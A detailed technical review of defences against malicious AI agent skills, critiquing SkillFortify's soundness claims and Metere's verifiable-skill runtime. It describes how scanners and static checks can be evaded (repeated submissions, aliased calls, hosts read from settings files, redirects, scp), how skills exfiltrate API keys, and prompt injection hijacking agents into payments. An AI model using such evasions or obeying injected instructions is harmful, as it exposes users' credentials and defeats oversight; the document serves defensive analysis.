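If a scanner has 92.59% recall and its misses are independent, an attacker who submits one version of a malicious skill has a 7% chance of getting it through. The chance that at least one version gets through rises to 54% with ten versions and 95% with 39. At 98.4% recall, the best in *MalSkillBench*, the attacker needs 186 versions for a 95% chance. Hu and colleagues paid 1.3 to 3.3 cents for each working malicious tool, so 186 versions would cost between $2.40 and $6.10 at the same rate.

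Real attempts wouldn't be independent. Versions of one skill share features, so a scanner that catches the first may catch many of the others. But scanners usually report which lines they flagged, and an attacker can use that information instead of guessing. The attacker's chance of success could therefore be higher than the formula gives.

Recall also counts each skill once, no matter how many people install it. If an attacker tests 39 versions of a skill against a scanner and publishes the only one that passes, the scanner has caught 38 of them but doesn't protect anyone who downloads the published version.

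Existing sets of skills found in the wild contain little evidence about attackers who work this way. The set of 157 skills came from two registries that had no mandatory security review, so attackers there had little reason to study scanners. Only 25 of the skills used disguised code or hidden instructions. A more informative test would give an attacker access to the scanner and a fixed number of attempts, then measure how often the attacker succeeds.

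A marketplace can make each attempt take more time and effort by keeping some of its checks private, limiting how often an account can submit skills, and banning accounts that submit malicious ones. ClawHub requires a publisher's GitHub account to be at least a week old, which adds some delay, but attackers can prepare accounts in advance. Private checks also make it harder for outsiders to measure how well the scanner works.

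## Static analysis with a soundness theorem

A detector's error rates are measured on skills already collected, but a soundness theorem also covers skills nobody has written yet, as long as they fit its model. Bhardwaj, an independent researcher, built SkillFortify to bring this kind of guarantee to agent skills. The tool infers which capabilities a skill uses and compares them with those it declares. He proves that if the tool finds no violations, the skill can't exceed its declared capabilities.

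SkillFortify's soundness theorem assumes a complete summary of what a skill can do. The tool builds this summary by matching patterns in the skill's text, which can miss some of what the skill does, so the tool's actual guarantee is much weaker than the theorem's.

### The attacker and the perfect sandbox

Researchers who study network protocols often use an attacker model that Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao published in 1983. Their attacker controls the network and can read, insert, alter and drop messages, but can't break the encryption. In Bhardwaj's version, DY-Skill, the messages are skill packages, each with a name, a version, contents and declared capabilities. His attacker has the same four powers, and can also alter entries in a registry and write skills whose code does more than their manifests declare. The attacker still can't forge a signature without the key.

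The model divides a skill's life into five stages: installing, loading, configuring, running and saving data. It then lists which of six kinds of attack can occur at each stage. Prompt injection, for example, can occur during loading, configuring or running, while an attacker who imitates a popular skill's name acts only during installing.

Bhardwaj proves that no other attacker in this setting can do more than the DY-Skill attacker. The proof sorts an attacker's possible actions into ordinary computation and categories that match the six powers, so the result nearly restates the definition. It's a useful checklist of threats, but the soundness proof for the static analysis never uses it. For instance, the model includes an attacker who replaces a package after the scan, but no scan of the original files can detect the replacement.

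The original Dolev–Yao model assumes perfect encryption, and DY-Skill assumes a perfect sandbox, in which a skill can't reach any resource outside its declared capabilities. Such a sandbox would guarantee capability containment for every skill without any analysis, so a containment proof that assumed one would be circular. Bhardwaj's static proofs don't use this assumption. SkillFortify doesn't include a sandbox, and his separate theorem about runtime confinement describes a design for a future one.

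### Running a program on summaries

SkillFortify's theory comes from abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. The analyser runs a program on summaries of values, such as ranges, instead of on actual values. Suppose every receipt in the expense-report skill is for an amount between 0 and 500, and every exchange rate is between 0.5 and 2. The converted amount must be between 0 and 1,000. This one calculation covers every possible receipt, although some values in the range may never occur.

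A transfer function computes a summary of a step's output from the summaries of its inputs. When a program can take either of two branches, the analyser combines the summaries of both. For a loop, it repeats the calculation until the summary stops changing.

The choice of summary determines what an analyser can prove. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) suggests summarising a file path or a network host as a pattern. For the expense script, the summary of a request could be "the rates host, followed by any path". Bhardwaj uses a coarser summary with one entry for each of eight resources: the file system, the network, environment variables, the shell, other skills, the clipboard, the browser and databases. Each entry has one of four levels:

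- NONE means no access.
- READ allows the skill to observe a resource without changing it.
- WRITE allows both observation and changes.
- ADMIN also allows the skill to grant or revoke access for others.

The levels form a ladder, written NONE ⊑ READ ⊑ WRITE ⊑ ADMIN, where ⊑ means "no higher than". To combine two summaries, the analyser takes the higher level for each resource. There are 4⁸, or 65,536, possible summaries. (The soundness proof gives this number as the longest possible series of increases. The correct figure is 24, three steps for each of eight resources, but the proof only needs the series to be finite.)

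A pair of translations called a Galois connection links these summaries to real behaviour. The first, α, takes a set of things the program might do and returns the lowest summary that covers all of them. The second, γ, takes a summary and returns everything it allows. For any set of behaviours S and any summary a, they must satisfy:

α(S) ⊑ a if and only if S ⊆ γ(a)

A summary is high enough for a set of behaviours exactly when it allows all of them. For example, if a script only reads receipts and downloads exchange rates, α returns READ for the file system and READ for the network. γ maps this summary back to a much larger set of behaviours, which includes reading the user's SSH keys and contacting any host. The summary therefore over-approximates what the script does, which soundness allows.

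### Checking the expense-report skill

SkillFortify analyses a skill in three phases. It first infers a level for each resource from features of the text:

- A web address implies at least READ for the network, and an HTTP method that changes data, such as POST, implies at least WRITE.
- A shell command implies at least WRITE for the shell.
- A reference to an environment variable implies at least READ for the environment.
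- Words for file operations imply at least READ or WRITE for the file system, depending on the operation.

The other resources have similar rules. In the second phase, SkillFortify searches for known dangerous patterns, such as a download piped straight into a shell, much as the rule-based scanners do. In the third, it compares each resource's inferred level with its declared level and treats a higher inferred level as a violation.

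Bhardwaj describes a parser that reads SKILL.md and the code blocks inside it, so this example puts the expense script in such a block. The example also assumes that the parser can read the manifest's three capabilities. Reading receipts and writing a report together map to WRITE for the file system, and fetching rates maps to READ for the network. The script variant reads an API key from the environment and sends it in a POST request.

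| Resource | Declared | Inferred for the honest skill | Inferred for the script variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| File system | WRITE | WRITE | WRITE |
| Network | READ | READ | WRITE |
| Environment | NONE | NONE | READ |
| Other five resources | NONE | NONE | NONE |
| Result | | No violations | Violations for the network and the environment |

The check works here, and it would still find the environment violation if the author sent the key in the URL of an ordinary GET request. The prose variant correctly passes because it stays within its permissions.

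The honest SKILL.md tells the agent to run a script. If SkillFortify extracts that instruction as a shell command, the honest skill has an undeclared WRITE for the shell. The comparison also leaves out the names of the receipts folder and the rates host, so SkillFortify, like BIV, can't tell a skill that sends a declared key to a paid exchange-rate service from one that sends it to an attacker.

### The theorem and its proof

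The soundness theorem is that if SkillFortify reports no violations for a skill with declared capabilities, then no run of the skill accesses a resource at a level above the declared one.

Let U(r) be the highest level at which any run uses resource r, I(r) the level SkillFortify infers, and D(r) the declared level. The proof has the same two steps as the earlier check on the script's hosts:

1. The inference misses nothing, so U(r) ⊑ I(r) for every resource.
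2. There are no violations, so I(r) ⊑ D(r) for every resource.

Together, they give U(r) ⊑ D(r). The second step only compares eight pairs of levels, so the theorem stands or falls with the first.

To support the first step, Bhardwaj argues that each transfer function is sound and then extends the result to sequences, branches and loops. The extension is reasonable. Abstract interpretation usually requires repeated analysis of a loop, but SkillFortify analyses each loop only once. One pass is enough because its rules only record that an operation is present, and a second pass would find the same operations.

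SkillFortify also doesn't build a control-flow graph, a map of the order in which a program's statements can run. An analyser without one can still be sound if it assumes every statement might run, though it will raise more false alarms. SkillFortify's problem is with operations it doesn't recognise.

### Where the tool departs from the theorem

Suppose the expense skill keeps the address of the rates host in a settings file, and its script has a line such as `requests.get(settings["rates_host"])`. The script's text contains no web address, so the published rules don't infer any network access, although the script contacts a host every time it runs. A sound analyser would raise an alarm here. Nothing in the script is disguised, and many honest programmers would write it this way.

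Bhardwaj acknowledges this kind of case, saying that SkillFortify is sound only for the operations it extracts and that an address read from a file or a command assembled at run time is "outside the theorem, not a counterexample to it". But the theorem is stated for every run of the skill, and the request to the rates host happens in a run. The two statements are compatible only if "skill" means the list of extracted operations. The theorem then means only that if the highest level on the list is within the declaration, every level on the list is too. This is true by definition, and it doesn't cover the rest of the script, which the user also runs.

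The transfer functions have a related problem even when they match something. Finding a web address shows that a skill needs at least READ for the network, but the theorem requires an upper bound on what the skill can do. Python's `urlopen` function, for example, sends a POST request whenever the caller supplies data, even if the word "POST" appears nowhere in the script. The rules would then infer READ from the address, although the script uses WRITE.

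The proof doesn't rule this out. For the web-address rule, Bhardwaj assumes that the skill will make only GET requests and concludes that READ is high enough. His lemma about the transfer functions also bounds only behaviour that matches a pattern, and an attacker would try to hide in behaviour that matches none.

Another gap comes from treating the eight resources as independent. A skill that declares only WRITE for the shell could run `scp` to copy the user's SSH key to a remote machine. That command contains no web address or HTTP method, so the rules might infer only shell access and report no violation, even though the run read a private file and used the network. The run contradicts the theorem if those actions count as file and network access; if they count only as shell access, the theorem holds, but the NONE beside "network" misleads the user.

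Bhardwaj could repair this by making shell access imply every other capability. But agents routinely run a skill's scripts through the shell, so many skills would need to declare shell access, and almost any behaviour would then satisfy their manifests. Permission to call another skill needs similar treatment, because the second skill may have capabilities that the first one lacks.

SkillFortify compares D(r) with I(r) only if the skill declares a capability set, and Bhardwaj's own survey found that none of the three main skill ecosystems requires a declaration that limits what a skill can do. For a skill without a declaration, the theorem doesn't apply, and the user gets only the results of the pattern search. An installer could treat a missing declaration as NONE for every resource, but it would then reject nearly every skill on the market.

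Finally, a READ limit on the network doesn't prevent theft even if the analyser enforces it perfectly. A script can put an API key in the URL of a GET request, and the receiving server can record the key.

### Results on 540 generated skills

Bhardwaj tested SkillFortify on 540 skills that he generated with a program, half of them malicious. The set contained 180 Claude Code skills, 180 OpenClaw skills and 180 MCP server configurations. Each malicious skill contained one of 13 types of attack. SkillFortify classified a skill as malicious if the scan produced at least one finding of medium severity or higher.

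It found 250 of the 270 malicious skills, a recall of 92.59% (95% interval 88.84% to 95.15%). It flagged none of the 270 benign skills, so precision was 100%, and the 95% interval for the false-positive rate is 0% to 1.4%. The earlier calculations about rare malicious skills used the 92.59% recall and a 1.4% false-positive rate. The whole scan took about 0.3 seconds.

| Type of attack | Skills found |
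|---|---|
| Code execution, file tampering, privilege escalation, hidden-data exfiltration, reverse shells and cryptocurrency mining | 126 of 126 |
| Credential theft | 29 of 30 |
| Encoded or disguised payloads | 25 of 26 |
| Exfiltration through DNS (the internet's address lookup system) | 17 of 18 |
| Exfiltration through web requests | 28 of 30 |
| Prompt injection | 21 of 24 |
| Typosquatting | 4 of 8 |
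| Dependency confusion | 0 of 8 |

In a dependency confusion attack, the attacker publishes a skill with the same name as a company's private skill, so that an installer fetches the wrong version. The files may look normal, and a scanner would need a list of the company's private names to notice the collision. It would also need a list of popular skills to detect typosquatting, in which the attacker slightly misspells a popular skill's name.

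These two types account for 12 of the 20 misses. Together, the results by attack type and by format show that the other eight were all MCP configurations, which contain little text to search. Among skills built around a SKILL.md file, SkillFortify therefore missed only some of the attacks that relied on names.

That result reflects the benchmark more than real skills. Bhardwaj derived its 13 attack types from much the same incidents and studies as SkillFortify's detection patterns, and each malicious skill contained a single, known attack. He describes the 92.59% as a lower bound for attacks that a scanner can detect from a skill's contents, but also notes that real attackers may combine techniques or use disguises missing from the benchmark. Either could push recall well below that figure.

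The benign skills were also easy to classify, because Bhardwaj generated them to use only the capabilities they declared, with no unnecessary network access or commands. Honest skills on a marketplace are much messier, as the false alarms from other scanners show. The 1.4% upper limit allows for chance in the choice of 270 generated skills, but not for the difference between generated and marketplace skills. Bhardwaj agrees that skills from real installations would be a harder test. He didn't run any other scanner on the benchmark, so the results can't show whether SkillFortify is better than its rivals.

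Bhardwaj also tested whether information-flow analysis improved on pattern matching. He had expected it to, but reports that pattern matching alone found all 250 skills. The information-flow rule fired 44 times, always on a skill that the patterns had already flagged. The rule looks for encoded data and an outside network address in the same skill, so it is simpler than the taint analysis described earlier.

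The headline score therefore measures the pattern catalogue, not the theorem. Bhardwaj says that the formal part doesn't contribute extra detections. For example, one of his sample skills declares only that it reads environment variables, but its code clearly violates that declaration by posting them to an outside server. Yet he attributes its detection to a pattern match and an information-flow finding, without mentioning the capability check.

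To test the theorem, someone would instead have to record what a large number of skills do when they run, then search for one that passed the check but exceeded its declaration.

### The author's scope and the claims that conflict with it

In the revised paper, Bhardwaj says the theorem concerns capability containment, not malware, and covers only behaviour that the analyser models. He says SkillFortify isn't sound as a malware detector, given the 20 skills it missed. He also excludes what a language model does after reading a skill's instructions, so the guarantee doesn't cover the prose variant.

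Other passages still make stronger claims:

| Where the claim appears | Claim | What the paper says elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Adding information-flow analysis reveals attacks that pattern matching misses | It added no detections |
| Section on confinement | A skill that passes can't exfiltrate data | The guarantee covers only extracted operations |
| Discussion of the detection results | Soundness guarantees that every finding is a genuine violation | A sound analysis may raise false alarms, and their absence here is a result of the test |
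| Related work | SkillFortify guarantees that tools are safe to invoke | The theorem doesn't show that a skill is free of malice |

The claim about findings confuses soundness with completeness, although Bhardwaj distinguishes them correctly in the very next part of his evaluation.

He also compares SkillFortify with Astrée, an analyser that engineers used to prove that the flight software of the Airbus A380 had no errors of certain kinds. He says Astrée can offer more because the property it checks is decidable from the program's text, but Rice's theorem rules that out for programs in general. Astrée has the advantage because its designers gave it a sound rule for every construct in the restricted form of C it accepts, and it raises an alarm when it can't exclude an error, whereas SkillFortify ignores what it doesn't recognise.

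Most users will see the product description, not the paper. An earlier version of *SkillFortify*'s description on PyPI, the public index from which people install Python packages, promised "mathematical proof that your skills are safe". A later version says that if there are no violations, "the capability bounds in the formal model are assured". This is closer to the theorem, but a user would have to know that the formal model leaves out an address read from a settings file.

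### Starting from hazards instead of permissions

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different route to formal guarantees. It focuses on harm from combining tools that each work properly, more than on whether any one tool stays within its permissions. In its example, an agent can list and change calendar events and send emails. A user books a private medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting. Without any attacker involved, the agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues.

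They identify such hazards with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that safety engineers use in fields such as aviation:

1. List everyone the agent affects, such as the user and the other people at the meeting.
2. Ask what each of them values, and turn each value into a possible loss. Privacy, for instance, becomes the disclosure of private information.
3. Work out which behaviours of the system could cause each loss.
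4. Decide which losses matter enough to prevent, and write requirements that would prevent them.
5. Turn the requirements into rules that a program can enforce.

One rule for the calendar agent restricts where data may flow by forbidding emails that contain information private to anyone other than the recipient. Another governs the order of actions by requiring the agent to email every participant immediately after it changes an event.

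Doshi and colleagues sort such rules into four groups. A blocklist forbids certain actions, a mustlist requires others, and an allowlist lets safe ones proceed without the user's confirmation. The fourth group requires confirmation for anything uncertain or especially risky. A program separate from the agent would check each tool call before it takes effect, so the guarantee wouldn't depend on the model obeying the rules.

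To apply the rules, that program needs information about the kind of data it is handling. Doshi and colleagues therefore propose extending MCP to require tools to label their capabilities, the confidentiality of their data and whether their outputs are trustworthy. The program could then stop any data marked "private" from reaching a tool that writes to an outside service.

The idea was tested on a model of the calendar agent written in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. The Alloy Analyzer examines every sequence of steps up to a fixed limit. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences that leaked private data. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule events and notify people. This is stronger than trying a few sequences by hand, but it doesn't cover sequences beyond the limit or errors in the labels.

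Bhardwaj calls Doshi and colleagues' paper the closest academic work to his own and criticises it for having no implementation or evaluation. They had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules, but his summary leaves out their Alloy model, which provides a checked result about a small system.

The proposal could in principle stop the prose variant of expense-report, which SkillFortify can't do. If the user's API key were labelled "private" and the rates host counted as an outside service, the program would block the key from being sent or ask the user first. But the key would need that label, and a key that the user typed into the chat didn't come from a labelled tool. The script variant might also succeed, because the theft happens inside a single call to run the script, and a program that checks only tool calls can't detect it.

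Labels can also be trusted only as far as the people who write them. A malicious skill's author could label stolen data "public". Doshi and colleagues expect companies to trust the labels on their own tools, but say an open market would need certification or some other way to establish trust.

### A more detailed analysis of scripts

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (May 2026) returns to script analysis with a stricter requirement for the inference. The analyser must compute an over-approximation of all the script's possible effects on the system, in finite time and without running the script.

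This is the first step of Bhardwaj's proof, and the one that SkillFortify's rules don't establish. The proposed summaries would also keep path and host patterns. An analyser could then tell a request to the declared rates host from one to the attacker's host, even in a skill that has permission to read the key and use the network.

The check would reject some honest authors' scripts, such as one that read the host's address from a settings file. Shell commands would be even harder to analyse, because the analyser would need a rule for each outside program that a script calls, including `curl`, `scp` and Python itself, or would have to treat the program as able to do anything.

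## Skills that carry a checkable proof

The script analysis in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* is part of a larger scheme by Alfredo Metere, of the Californian company Enclawed. Whoever runs a sound analysis can rely on the result, but anyone who downloads the skill later has to trust that person's report of it. Metere wants a skill to come with evidence that the user's own machine can check.

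### Proof-carrying code

George Necula introduced this idea in 1997 under the name proof-carrying code. A producer whom the user doesn't trust sends a program together with a mathematical proof that it is safe:

1. The user sets a safety policy, such as "the program contacts only the rates host".
2. The producer finds a proof that the program obeys the policy and attaches it.
3. The user's machine reads the program and works out for itself which statement the proof must establish.
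4. A small checker confirms that every step of the proof is valid and that it ends in that statement. Only then does the machine run the program.

This is practical because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. Suppose the expense script builds its web addresses in a loop. The producer might supply the claim that the variable `url` always starts with the address of the rates host. The checker only has to confirm that the claim holds before the loop, that each pass preserves it, and that every request uses `url`. If someone later alters the script, the machine derives a new statement, and the old proof usually won't prove it. If it does, the altered script also obeys the policy.

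The machine has to derive the statement to be proved itself, because otherwise a producer could send a valid proof of something irrelevant. *ProsaBuddy* (2026) deals with the same problem in a system where language-model agents write proofs about real-time software. The system saves a copy of the original statement before the agents start and rejects the finished proof if the statement has changed.

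Few skill authors could write such proofs by hand, but language models may soon write them instead. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) reports that Claude Code developed a substantial proof about a compiler over roughly 96 hours, starting from a template and with human guidance. The user doesn't need to trust the model that wrote a proof, because the checker accepts only valid steps.

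### The runtime behind Metere's scheme

Metere's scheme runs on enclawed, his hardened version of the OpenClaw assistant. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, starts from the problem of approval prompts. A cautious runtime asks a person to approve every irreversible action, such as sending an email, but busy people soon approve everything. He therefore gives each skill one of four verification levels and lets the runtime ask less often about skills at the higher levels:

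- **Unverified:** a person approves every irreversible call.
- **Declared:** a trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches that its effects stay within its declared capabilities. The runtime approves declared calls automatically.
- **Tested:** the skill has also passed trial runs with agents prompted to be destructive. The runtime checks its audit log against what actually changed during each session.
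- **Formal:** the skill also has a machine-checkable proof. The runtime treats it exactly like a tested skill.

A proof therefore saves the user no more prompts than a trusted signer's opinion does, but it gives a better reason to go without them.

The manifest lists capabilities from a set of nine, including contacting a host, reading a path, starting a program and making a payment. Most entries name a target, so a skill can declare access to one host instead of the whole network. Skill authors would have to add this list. OpenClaw's *Using ClawHub* describes metadata fields for the programs, configuration files and environment variables that a skill needs, but those fields don't limit what the skill can do.

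Metere treats a skill's scripts and its natural-language instructions differently. The scripts are deterministic, so an analyser can work out in advance what they might do. For the instructions, he assumes the model is an unpredictable adversary that may request any tool call at any time, so the proof doesn't depend on which model the user runs or whether it follows the instructions.

His worked example is a skill that summarises web pages. A Python script downloads a page from an address under example.com, saves it in a cache folder, and reads it back to produce the summary. The manifest declares two capabilities, contacting such addresses and reading the cache.

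### Method A: listing what the scripts can do

Method A uses abstract interpretation to list each script's possible effects. An effect is a capability paired with a summary of its target. For example, if a script calls `requests.get(u)`, the analyser records network access to any host `u` could refer to.

For the web-page summariser, the analyser finds three effects: contacting example.com addresses, reading the cache and writing to the cache. The manifest doesn't list the cache write, so the check fails. The operator (the person or company running the agent) can either add the write to the manifest or change the script. Metere says a review of the skill's prose had missed this write. The omission was an honest mistake, and he expects the method to catch many like this because authors often update a script and forget the manifest.

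The example is slightly inconsistent because it classes the cache write as reversible, while Method A treats opening a file to overwrite it as an irreversible write. Metere defines a write as reversible only if it passes through the runtime's transaction buffer, which holds changes until the runtime commits them or rolls them back. A Python script that writes straight to disk would bypass the buffer, so an operator who declared only a reversible write could fail the check again.

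Some constructs, such as Python's `eval`, can do anything because they run whatever text they receive as code. If a script can reach such a construct, Method A assigns the script every possible effect, written ⊤ ("top"). It does the same when a script starts an outside program, unless that program is another analysed script in the same skill. An ordinary manifest doesn't permit every effect, so the skill fails the check.

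This is sound, but it excludes legitimate skills that use outside programs to convert images or manage code. Metere accepts that the formal level is unsuitable for skills that run arbitrary code. He also claims, citing his earlier experiments, that constructs like `eval` are rare in well-curated skills, but those experiments tested the audit log and didn't count how often skills use such constructs.

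Metere's soundness theorem has the same form as Bhardwaj's and also needs rules that never leave out an effect. His rule for `requests.get` does leave some out. The function follows redirects by default, so a page under example.com can send the script to another host, perhaps one on the user's private network. A sound rule would have to return "any host" unless the script turned redirects off. The web-page summariser would then fail the check even after its author declared the cache write.

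Method A would catch the script variant of expense-report, because the attacker's host isn't in the manifest. It wouldn't stop the script from reading the API key, because the nine capabilities don't include reading environment variables. If the script sent the key to the declared rates host, Method A would accept the script.

### Method B: a dispatcher that rejects undeclared calls

The model acts by sending the runtime a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. Metere routes all requests through one function, the dispatcher, and gives this function a refinement type. An ordinary type might say that a value is a whole number, while a refinement type adds a condition, such as "and is between 1 and 12". The dispatcher accepts only this type of request:

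{e : Request | cap(e) ∈ D}

Here cap(e) is the capability request e needs, and D is the set of capabilities the manifest declares. A type checker rejects the runtime's own code if any part of it could call the dispatcher without first establishing that the condition holds.

Suppose hidden instructions on a web page lead the model to attempt a payment while it is using the summariser. The summariser's manifest doesn't declare payments, so the dispatcher blocks the attempt. This works even if the instructions completely mislead the model, so it is a much firmer defence than using another model to detect them.

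The model writes requests while the runtime is running, so the runtime has to test each one as it arrives. The type checker's role is to prove that no code path skips this test. Metere's description of an undeclared call as a compile-time error therefore can't be literally true of these requests. Metere also calls a run-time check that duplicates the type "at best redundant" and recommends keeping only one of the two. Removing the run-time test would be a serious mistake, especially in TypeScript, which discards its types before the program runs. The shipped dispatcher does perform the test at run time.

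The guarantee has two further conditions. The runtime must assign the right capability to each request, and it must have no other route from the model to the computer's files and network. Metere leaves the second condition to inspection or a separate analyser.

He also derives a limit of log₂(|D| + 1) bits per call on the information a compromised model can leak through tool calls, where |D| is the number of declared capabilities. Under his vocabulary, expense-report would need four capabilities, including one to start the script, so the limit would be log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. But this limit counts only the choice of capability, not the arguments. In the prose variant, the model passes the user's API key to the script as a reference. A random key of 40 letters and digits contains about 238 bits, all of which leak in one permitted call.

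### Method C: searching for gaps in the audit log

Metere's audit rule compares a set of files or other objects before and after a session and checks the changes against the runtime's log. Every change must match a logged action that the runtime approved and carried out, and every such log entry must match a change. A mismatch can reveal an action that bypassed the gate, a forged log entry, a silent failure or an action on the wrong target.

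The comparison covers the operation and its target but not the content. If the operator approves adding one line to a file and the agent adds a different line to the same file, the log still matches.

Metere tested the rule in 27,000 simulated runs, of which a fifth were clean and the rest had an inserted fault. The rule made no mistakes, but the faults were the four kinds that it detects by definition, so the result mainly confirms that he programmed it correctly. In a harder test, ten families of language models wrote 4,816 attacks and 4,908 legitimate requests. The open-source runtime, which also had a scanner for sensitive data, stopped 76.3% of the attacks and blocked no legitimate requests.

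Metere attributes the missed attacks to models that refused or wrote malformed or harmless payloads, and reports 100% recall on the rest. But he counts a payload as harmless if its operation and target are benign, which could also exclude attacks hidden in the content.

Method C uses bounded model checking to look for violations of the audit rule before the skill runs. This technique searches every possible session up to a fixed number of steps, K. Metere expresses a violation as a logical formula that is true if, at some step, the world changed but the log contains no approved call to explain it. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether such formulas can be true, then returns either an example of a violation or a proof that none exists within K steps.

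He sets K at about 100 calls, which he gives as the typical capacity of the transaction buffer. For longer sessions, the runtime performs a check each time the buffer empties. That check can detect a violation only after it has happened, which is too late to recall an email. The 100-call bound is also somewhat arbitrary, because *enclawed* (Metere, 2026) limits the buffer by memory, with a default of half the computer's RAM, and a session of small calls could fit far more than 100.

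For the summariser with its corrected manifest, Metere reports that the solver Z3 found no violation within 100 calls. However, the formula covers only half of the audit rule, because it tests for changes that the log doesn't explain but not for log entries with no matching change.

### Testing the composition theorem

Metere's main theorem combines the three methods. He concludes that if a skill passes all of them and the runtime keeps checking its audit log, the skill stays within its declared capabilities, D, in every session the runtime admits. Let S be the scripts' effects and M the effects of the model's tool calls. The core of the argument is that Method A shows S ⊆ D and Method B shows M ⊆ D, so S ∪ M ⊆ D.

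However, Metere's definition of containment also counts requests that the dispatcher denies. If a hijacked model requests a payment, the dispatcher blocks it and no money moves, but the session still counts as uncontained. Since he assumes that the model may request anything, this can happen with any manifest that omits a capability. Reading "every session the runtime admits" as excluding sessions with a denied request would avoid the problem, but the theorem would then not cover the cases where the dispatcher matters most.

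The fix is to define containment over effects that actually happen. Method B supports this definition, which is also the one most users care about, but only if the runtime denies undeclared calls outright. Metere has the runtime do this in one passage of his companion paper, but in another he lets undeclared calls go to a person who may approve them.

Code that the model writes during a session causes a more serious problem. If a manifest lets the agent start Python, the model could write a program that deletes files and ask the runtime to run it. Method B allows the request because starting Python is permitted, and Method A has examined only the scripts that came with the skill, so neither checks the deletion. Method A assumes that any outside program started by a script could do anything, but Method B does not assume this about programs the model starts. For the theorem to hold, either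 the manifest must let the agent start only analysed scripts, or everything else must run in a sandbox.

Method C isn't needed for the conclusion. It concerns whether the log is accurate, and a log could accurately record an undeclared action. Its result also gives little information about the particular skill. The shipped version identifies each search by a hash of only the declared capabilities and the bound, so the honest expense-report skill and both malicious variants would produce the same search and verdict.

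The prose variant passes all three methods, because the theft stays within the manifest and the log records every step correctly.

### The evidence bundle and its re-check

A skill at the formal level comes with four extra files:

- the effects that Method A found in each script, with the version of the analyser and its rules
- the type checker's evidence for Method B
- the formula for Method C and the solver's proof that no violation exists
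- a signed statement that ties these files to the manifest and names the tools that produced them

When the runtime starts, it verifies the signatures and confirms that the signer is allowed to vouch for skills at this level. It then repeats Method A on the scripts, the type-check of the dispatcher against the manifest, and the search for audit violations. A script that has changed since the author produced the bundle should give different results and fail.

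Metere calls this "the precise structure of proof-carrying code", but his user repeats the whole of Method A, whereas Necula's runs a small checker that is much simpler than the tools that found the proof. Metere describes the supplied results as a cache for comparison, so the user could run the same analysis on a skill that came without a bundle. If the analyser misses an effect, it will miss it again at start-up, and the matching results will look like confirmation. The solver's proof for Method C is closer to Necula's idea, because an independent checker can verify it.

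The paper is also unclear about what happens when the re-check fails. Some passages say the runtime refuses to load the skill, while another says it lowers the skill to the declared level, where the runtime still approves declared calls automatically. If the check found the undeclared host in the script variant, the runtime could lower the skill's level, approve the agent's request to run the script, and let the script send the key, unless another layer, such as a network filter, stopped it. Refusing to load the skill, or lowering it to unverified, would be much safer.

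### Theory and shipped code

Metere has released all three methods and the bundle tools as JavaScript modules in enclawed. The modules are simpler than the designs in his paper:

| Part | Design | Shipped code |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | Data-flow analysis with a rule for every kind of operation that can have an effect | Regular expressions for Python, shell scripts and JavaScript or TypeScript |
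| Method B | A dispatcher verified by a type checker | A dispatcher that tests each request as it arrives, plus a trial of every capability in the vocabulary |
| Method C | An SMT solver | A program that tries every sequence of calls |

Metere is open about these substitutions. He says that users can plug in the heavier tools later and that someone could audit the default code in an afternoon.

The substitution in Method A undermines the theorem. Metere calls the result "conservative by construction" because the patterns assign every effect to `eval` and a few similar constructs. But like SkillFortify's patterns, they ignore operations they don't recognise. For example, a script can import Python's file-deleting function, `os.remove`, under the name `tidy`. A pattern for `os.remove(` won't match a call to `tidy(`. Plugging in Semgrep or CodeQL, as Metere suggests, might catch more of these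 tricks, but they are bug-finding tools and aren't designed to account for every effect.

Method B loses the least because its capability vocabulary is finite. Testing every capability can show that the dispatcher refuses each undeclared one, but not that the rest of the runtime never bypasses the dispatcher.

For Method C, the number of sequences is (|D| + 1)ᴷ, because each call can use any declared capability or fall into one other category. Ten capabilities and eight calls give 11⁸, or about 2.1 × 10⁸, sequences. A computer checking a million sequences per second would finish in under four minutes.

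The corrected web-page summariser has only three capabilities, but Metere sets the bound at 100 calls. That gives 4¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, sequences, which the same computer would need roughly 5 × 10⁴⁶ years to check. In an hour, it could cover sessions of up to 15 calls. The shipped program therefore can't reproduce Metere's reported Z3 result by trying every sequence. There may be a shortcut. If the gate's decision and the log entry for each call never depend on earlier calls, checking a single call covers sessions of any length.

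The modules pass all 53 of their unit tests, which check that the patterns match sample code, the dispatcher rejects undeclared requests, the search finds planted audit violations, and the re-check detects altered evidence and unauthorised signers. A test that finds `eval` shows that the pattern for `eval` works, but not that a script has no other way to run hidden code.

The tests also don't measure how many marketplace skills would pass, how often the check would reject a legitimate one, or how easily an attacker could evade the patterns. The paper demonstrates the tools on a sample skill and doesn't report a trial on a larger collection.

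### The assumptions and remaining risks

Metere lists several attacks that his methods eliminate, provided that the script analyser is sound, the search bound covers the transaction buffer, and the runtime works correctly. The shipped analyser, a pattern matcher, is not sound. The companion paper also assumes that no attacker has the operator's signing key or has tampered with the runtime or the stored log. The theorem also needs a runtime that enforces its rules, but Metere's enclawed has a mode that only warns about violations, meant for development and for users outside regulated industries.

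He also acknowledges risks that would remain even if all of this held:

- The model can reveal private information in an ordinary reply, without using any capability.
- Someone can change a file between the moment the runtime approves an action and the moment it carries it out.
- An attacker can pressure or trick the operator into approving a harmful request.
- Information can leak through side channels, such as the timing of network traffic.
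- The analyser, type checker and solver can contain bugs. Metere's answer is to name the exact versions in the bundle so that people can audit them once and reuse the audit.

One of the attacks Metere lists as "eliminated" probably belongs among these risks. He argues that a skill without permission to make payments can't gain it by cooperating with a skill that has it, because the dispatcher checks each skill against its own manifest. But both skills' instructions can be in the model's context at the same time, so a malicious note-taking skill could tell the model to change the recipient the next time it uses the payment skill. The dispatcher would allow the payment because it would fall within the payment skill's manifest.

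### Proofs for single actions

Several other schemes from 2026 attach evidence to an agent's actions rather than to the skill it has loaded. This matters for the prose variant, where the skill's permissions are reasonable and only the content of one request is wrong.

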